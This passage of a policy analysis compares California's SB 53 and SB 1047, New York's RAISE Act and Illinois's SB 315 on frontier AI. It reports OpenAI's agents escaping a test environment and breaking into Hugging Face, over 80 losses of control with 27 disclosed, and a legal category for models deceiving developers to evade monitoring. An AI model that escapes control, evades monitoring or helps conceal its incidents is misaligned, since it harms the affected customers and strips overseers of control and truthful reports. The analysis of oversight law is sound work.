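| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Add an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |
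| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are confidential and go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that trained a frontier model and never published a report would break the law but would not face that penalty. The attorney general might still act against it under California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 preserves existing remedies. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue a developer of either size.

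The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover bad medical advice that a chatbot gives to thousands of people, however much harm it does in total.

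### The duties that go beyond reporting

The main duty beyond disclosure is that companies must follow their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) that companies choose the rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it" (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a company could say that it rarely uses outside evaluators, but it would still have to disclose the extent of their involvement in each model's report, which would make the weak commitment visible.

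SB 53 holds each developer to its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to pausing a release whenever a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, and another commits only to "considering appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model without pausing, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 1047 would have treated them more alike, because it would have judged each developer's care against an outside standard. SB 53 relies on embarrassment to discourage weaker promises, since a company that weakens its framework must publish its reasons.

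The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53's whistleblower rules also go beyond reporting, because they restrict how a company treats its staff. They cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. An engineer on the product team who discovers a dangerous flaw may fall outside SB 53's special protection, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing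 who qualifies.

### What legislators removed, and who changed position

SB 53 was already light when its opponents started on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy them. They:

- dropped the outside audits planned for 2030
- raised the revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
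- removed contractors from the whistleblower rules
- made assessments of internal use confidential
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) describes the law as weakened by tech industry lobbying. The committee's list supports this. Despite the concessions, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry lobby, still opposed the bill in September 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it unless amended. The committee cautioned that some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 but approved the lighter final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

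In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. A year later it backed SB 53 outright. The new bill fitted what Anthropic already did, since the large developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the bill's findings describe this as established practice. For such a company, a law that makes its competitors do the same requires little extra work and may even be useful.

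OpenAI's history is less clear. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Shen and Lim describe its attitude to SB 53 as soft support, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it a law the company once fought. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, refers to the company's claim that it publicly supported the law. These accounts may all describe the same lukewarm position, since a company can lobby for changes to a bill without asking for a veto.

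In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Constantin reports that it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The request came a month after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so it was partly damage control, but it would also have imposed new duties on competitors.

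Newsom also changed his position, though perhaps less than the two signatures suggest. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, quotes him as saying that the new law "does a little, not enough".

The lighter duties probably explain much of why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, but other things had changed too. By 2025 Newsom had a report from his own experts to cite, and a leading developer supported SB 53. SB 1047 had also faced heavy opposition from unusual places in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it, a rare step for a state bill.

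### How many models the law covers

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed 10^26 operations. Shen and Lim counted three in September 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 10 to 80 by the start of 2027. These figures are compatible because Epoch AI expected the number to rise quickly. Even the count of three depends on outside estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

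SB 53 adds to the uncertainty by counting the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. An outside estimate that covers only the main training run would put the model below it.

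If a different company did the reinforcement learning, the model would still be a frontier model. But that company might not be a frontier developer, because the definition refers, ambiguously, to the computing power that "the person has used".

SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state when they cross the threshold. The EU's Article 52 does require such notice, and Biden's order required reports on planned training, but California's transparency reports need not include training compute, and the state has no register of covered models. If a company publishes nothing because it believes its model took 9 × 10^25 operations, the attorney general would have to notice the missing report, suspect a higher figure and demand the records.

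The biggest developers already publish long documents about every major model, and SB 53 lets these count as transparency reports. So the uncertainty matters mostly for companies near the threshold and for those that would prefer to publish less.

### The alleged breaches of 2026

The first public accusation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised unusual cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

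In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each with different safeguards.

According to Forlini, by September OpenAI had published no tiers for any major model released since then, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. If a court found three violations, the penalty would be at most $3 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

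OpenAI again said it complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published those results. Under that policy, it gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. It described the governance framework as explaining how its existing practices matched regulators' requirements.

The Midas Project's case looks strongest on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so the published results can't supply what is missing. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes loss of control, and a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it does under its framework. The complaint about harmful manipulation is weaker on that point because manipulation alone is not on the law's list, though OpenAI's promise to follow its framework may still cover it. OpenAI could argue that it did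 the assessments and only left out the labels, but it would then have to explain where the summaries are.

These accusations show the law working partly as its designers intended. A nonprofit compared a company's promises with its publications and found an apparent gap, which it could not have done if the company had reported confidentially to the Commerce Department. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and none of the allegations seems to have led to one.

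### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

The state concluded that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho found, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary.

The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
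2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not as part of a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack clearly involved a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm, and someone could argue that it applies because the agents bypassed the barriers between them and the internet. But bypassing a barrier does not necessarily deceive the developer, and the increase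 in catastrophic risk would be hard to prove.

The September 2025 amendments probably widened the gap by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. This is an odd choice for a safety law, because reports of near misses, which come before anyone has died, are often the most useful.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack. It counted as an incident either a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the attack had met that definition, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law.

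It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on dangerous uses did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and the damage fell far short of critical harm. Its strongest relevant provision was the duty to take reasonable care before training began, but a court would have had to decide whether careless testing of a hacking model breached that duty.

SB 53 covers models in development to some extent, though people sometimes say it doesn't. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks. OpenAI may have sent some before July, but the summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell.

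The total number of incident reports under SB 53 is also unknown. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, aggregated figures every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November.

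The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) highlights a further allegation that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

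Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than the AI industry. The claims named at the top of the complaint do not include SB 53, and neither news account mentions it as a basis for the suit.

A breach of SB 53 could support the case without being a separate claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and California courts let plaintiffs use violations of other statutes to prove them. It is unclear whether Bonta intends to argue this, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies" and of making misleading statements about safety, both of which SB 53 forbids in certain circumstances.

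Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its safety duties, whereas the state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The older laws also don't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Their drawback is a smaller penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one, although the state is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

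If the lawsuit succeeds, the court's ruling will impose on developers something like the duty of care that SB 1047 would have created, even though SB 53 itself is lighter. California's general laws already gave the attorney general some power to act against dangerous conduct, and SB 53 explicitly left those laws in place.

### How much verification there is

On 10 November 2026, six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long assessment of SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026). The paper calls the law a critical first step and treats it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Because AI changes so quickly, legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 makes companies produce information now that can improve later laws.

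On this view, the law's light requirements are deliberate and temporary. According to the assessment, SB 53 probably won't be California's last law on the subject, and the state still needs to do three things: strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The Hugging Face episode strongly supports the concern about incidents.

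The assessment is more a guide for officials than an independent audit of the first year. Several contributors know the field well but have close connections to it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, helped write the governor's 2025 report. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out the law. Another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

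ARI is more critical, arguing that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so it must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 mostly support this. A nonprofit spotted the missing risk tiers, and according to the complaint, OpenAI itself learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state learned of the 80 incidents only after it started investigating. Audits would have been the obvious way to meet the "verify" half of the governor's principle, but legislators had removed them. Illinois later required audits in its version of the law.

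The reports can still be useful despite ARI's criticism. SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published promises, which makes them worth checking. But much of the information an outsider would need to check them is confidential or held by the company.

### The yearly review of definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can propose a new compute threshold or a measure other than compute, the flexibility Bommasani and colleagues had asked for.

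The department must consider federal and international thresholds, and consult companies, academics and open-source developers. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict, because a compute figure is easy to apply before training but hard for outsiders to verify, while tests that outsiders can often repeat require a finished model.

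The department can only advise, and only the legislature can amend the law. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation every year, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Removing it reassured companies that an official could not suddenly extend the law to them. It also made the 10^26 threshold harder to lower, and harder to raise if the number of covered models grows as fast as Epoch AI expects.

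The incident rule is easier to adjust. If the federal government adopts reporting requirements that are at least as strict, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates California's law.

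## New York: a safety bill amended into a transparency law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to California's vetoed bill than to SB 53. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 banned companies from releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators rewrote it afterwards. The rewritten law follows SB 53 and contains no such ban. Because the rewrite dealt with heavy and light duties together, it shows which ones lawmakers were willing to give up.

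### Three dates but two texts

The June bill was itself lighter than the first draft. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored it with state senator Andrew Gounardes, had wanted developers to write a safety plan, have outsiders review it, protect employees who flag risks and disclose serious incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators removed the outside audits and the whistleblower protections before the vote. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of those protections.

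A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025, so the text she signed was the June bill, and the negotiated version was still only an agreement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed this out at the time, although much news coverage described the negotiated version as the new law. Legislators introduced the amendment, S.8828, on 6 January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

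The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment postponed the start to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original start date. On a literal reading, New York therefore had a ban on releasing dangerous models for about a week. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the ban, and both chambers had already voted to remove it.

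### The versions compared

The table compares the June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amendment. The middle column shows Hochul's opening offer from early December. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes that offer based on the accounts of two people who had read it.

| | Passed in June 2025, signed in December | Hochul's first proposal | Amendment of March 2026 |
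|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk | Must describe the company's own approach | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects |
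| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Filing with the state | None | None reported | A statement, renewed every two years |

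The June bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, the same combination as in SB 1047. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if their computation cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold.

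Supporters wanted the distillation clause to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook". Losing the clause probably mattered less than that, because the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had spent $6 million on a single distilled model would have been exempt anyway.

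The switch from spending to revenue matters more, because a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it sells anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as an example. Under the final law, such a company would still have to publish a basic report with each frontier model and report serious incidents. But the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties only from large developers, a gap that New York copied from California.

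### The duties that disappeared

The amendment removed three substantive duties. The best known, a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, applied regardless of what the developer had found or believed. A court could therefore have ruled a release unlawful even if the developer had honestly judged it safe. Some accounts instead describe the ban as applying when a company's own tests showed such a risk.

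The second was a duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. The third was the standard for safety plans. Under the June text, as under SB 1047, a plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" if they worked, so following a weak plan would not have been enough.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and its safety plan promises only to monitor how customers use such models. Releasing the model might well have been illegal under the June text, but the final law allows it if the developer publishes a summary of its findings and does the monitoring.

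The final law kept most of the reporting duties. Large developers must still publish a safety plan, review it every year and avoid misleading statements about it. The amendment also added several duties from SB 53, including public reports on new models and confidential summaries about internal use.

However, the amendments also removed some light duties that would not have stopped a company from releasing anything. The June text let the attorney general and the homeland security division see an almost unredacted safety plan on request. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

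The most important loss among the light duties was the reporting of near misses. The June text counted the theft of a model's weights or a "critical failure" of technical controls as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The final law uses California's narrower definition, so the attack would probably not be reportable in New York either. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but only for incidents that meet the narrower definition.

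A duty's lightness therefore only partly explains whether it survived. California's law seems to explain more, since it contains no equivalent of the light duties that disappeared. The sponsors had bargained for the provisions that made New York's law stricter than California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), they won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident once the company reasonably believes it happened, even if it is not yet certain.

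### The statement that large developers must file

The final law does require large developers to file a statement with the state and renew it, which neither the June bill nor SB 53 required. This is the closest any of the state laws so far comes to registration. The rule, codified in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs.

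The statement must contain:

- every name under which the company does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its main owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the government's questions about the law.

A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more, so a developer that went public could drop most of its investors from the form.

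Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. For example, a private company that filed on 10 November 2026 would normally have until November 2028 to renew, but if a new investor bought 6 per cent of the company in March 2027, it would presumably have to renew then.

The rule resembles a permit requirement, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The attorney general could perhaps also seek up to $1 million, since the law penalizes large developers that fail to send the state a required document. These sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

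The statement also reveals less about models than the federal reports of 2023 or the EU's notices. It doesn't have to name any model, estimate its training compute or mention a planned training run. A developer that has already filed can start training a much larger model without telling the office.

Its main value is probably that the office must publish the names of all companies that have filed, leaving out only their contact details. As with the EU's list of models, outsiders could then check whether an obvious name is missing, which they can't do in California.

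The fee is also unusual. Large developers must pay all the costs of administering the law in "pro rata shares", but the statute does not specify how the office should calculate them. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The fee makes the office less dependent on the state's general budget.

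### Why Hochul followed California

Hochul gave two main reasons. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the June bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted the two states to have the same rules. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

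The first objection has some merit. The June bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk, and unlike SB 1047 it gave courts no list of factors to consider. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But vagueness can't explain the lower penalties or the removal of the distillation clause, because the penalties and the clause both had exact figures. The wish for uniform rules explains those changes better.

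The local industry, too, wanted uniformity. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that matching laws in New York and California would amount to "a national standard" (City & State, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards reducing "patchwork policy".

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, had asked Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against New York's AI bills. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). In December,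 Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked Bores in an advertisement while he was running for Congress.

The bill's supporters included trade unions, some start-ups and investors, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A poll found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025) a week before the signing, a group of parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Bores had held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

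One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the political fund had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered. The sources said Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which suggests she was doing more than granting the local industry's requests. California's text was an easy choice because another Democratic governor had just signed it and the large developers already had to prepare for it. President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed days before her decision, gave her another reason to want a common position with California.

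### What the sponsors thought they had lost

Before the deal, Bores and Gounardes regarded SB 53 as a minimum to build on. City & State reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of it, which made a veto likely if Hochul refused to compromise. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a copy and a veto. Large developers already had to follow those rules in California, so a copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish them.

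Afterwards, both sponsors called the compromise a victory. According to Route Fifty, Gounardes told City & State that legislators had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Their statement at the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), emphasizes the faster reports, the more detailed plans and the new office, but doesn't mention the ban on dangerous releases. Gounardes's claim is fair if he was comparing the law with California's at the time, though New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

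### What starts on 1 January 2027

All developer duties under the amended law start on 1 January 2027. From then on, large developers must have a published safety plan and follow it, and every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. Large developers must also file their statements by that date. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The supervising office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028.

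The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at an AI security company. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. The attorney general brings the main cases, while DIGIT can impose the smaller penalties for missing statements and unpaid fees.

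DIGIT can also write rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law doesn't give its agency this broad power. New York's statute specifically lets DIGIT consider new reporting and publication requirements, so it might be able to restore some of the near-miss reporting without another vote. Restoring the ban on dangerous releases would be harder, because nothing in the statute authorizes one. New York's reporting duties can therefore grow more easily than its substantive ones.

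Hochul's position may have shifted after the hacking incidents of 2026. In September she said that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November she said that AI regulation would feature prominently in her next annual address to the legislature (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). A compulsory kill switch would be a substantive duty and would probably need a new law.

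## Illinois: a transparency law with compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It copies most of what California and New York had enacted and adds compulsory outside audits, which legislators in both those states had dropped before passing their own laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audits a significant step beyond the other two laws.

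None of the law applies until January 2027, so it is too early to tell from it how long an audit duty lasts. But it passed with almost no votes against it, which weakens the idea that AI laws get through legislatures by being as light as possible.

### What Illinois copied and when it starts

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's laws. Its requirements for safety frameworks and reports on new models are also the same in substance. Its whistleblower rules follow California's. Its incident-reporting deadlines, ownership statement and penalties follow New York's, except that Illinois developers must renew the statement every year instead of every two years.

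Illinois also copied the weak parts of the earlier law, including its narrow definition of a serious incident, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable there either.

The duties start in two stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower rules, ownership statements and fees |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks and yearly audits |
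| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the state's first annual report on incidents |

The framework duty and the audits both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Summaries of the law often mention only the audits' late start. An auditor hired that January would be checking compliance with a duty only days old, although the large developers will already have frameworks for California and New York.

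### How the audit works

Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Auditors don't need a licence or official approval, and a developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

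The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the law, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, summarize the risks of internal use and avoid misleading statements. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe or whether the framework is strict enough.

The audit does not directly cover incident reporting, because it is in a different section of the law. Yet a developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following federal rules that the state recognizes as equivalent only if those rules require audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

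The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read these documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods used.

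Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state. The developer can black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed. The state also receives the redacted version. The law gives officials no clear right to the full report, though the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation.

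The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer could hire its first auditor in March 2028, receive the report in November and publish it in December. Newly covered companies get a 90-day grace period. If a developer's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and the audit duty would start on 1 April.

### What follows a bad audit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the auditor finds that the developer skipped the test for one of four models. The auditor must describe the failure and can recommend better procedures. The developer must publish the finding, but the law does not require it to follow the recommendations, withdraw the model or pass a second audit.

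The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking its own framework, which carries a penalty, and the audit report would make the violation much easier to prove. A developer that refuses an audit faces the same maximum penalties. The audit adds checked information but can't stop a product.

The Illinois law still gives outsiders more than California's does. In California, a nonprofit had to notice that OpenAI's published results lacked the risk tiers in the company's framework. An Illinois auditor would have to look for such gaps, and could see the internal records that would show whether the company had done the work. Developers will probably use one framework for all three states, so an unfavorable audit in Illinois could also help the attorneys general of California and New York.

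But audits also give developers more reason to promise little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, warns that nobody can meaningfully audit vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may" ask for outside advice. A developer with a vague framework could get a clean report every year.

### The votes and the coalition

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, state senator Mary Edly-Allen revived the bill, which had been idle for a year, by filing the first of her amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after she filed that amendment. The Republican leaders of both chambers were among the co-sponsors.

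One of those leaders, Senator John Curran, had at first criticized the bill. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that he complained on 13 May that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. Amendments the following week clarified who could do audits, what the audits had to cover and how they would protect confidential information. The amendments also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The requests for changes came from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger regulation.

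The governor and supporters in both chambers blamed Washington for leaving AI legislation to the states. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Representative Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, also preferred a federal approach but thought states had "no choice but to step in", according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

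Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first AI lab to back SB 315 (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI also supports it, although in April it backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, unless the developer caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the developer would have needed only to publish a safety plan, and the bill had no provision for enforcing it. Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

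A month later OpenAI testified for SB 315, which contains no such shield. In July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), listed independent audits among the core elements other states should copy.

The opponents were mostly trade groups. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because companies with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit. Kudon's better argument was that more companies will pass that threshold as the industry grows. He also complained that the audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Apple, worried that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to outsiders.

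### Why audits passed this time

Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company has kept its own promises. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits, but those would have checked compliance with much heavier duties.

That doesn't explain why legislators also removed audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were lighter. Several things had changed by May 2026. The large developers were already following California's law, so an audit would mostly check work they already had to do. Two of the leading labs endorsed the bill, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reads as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be onerous. The start date also gave developers about a year and a half to prepare.

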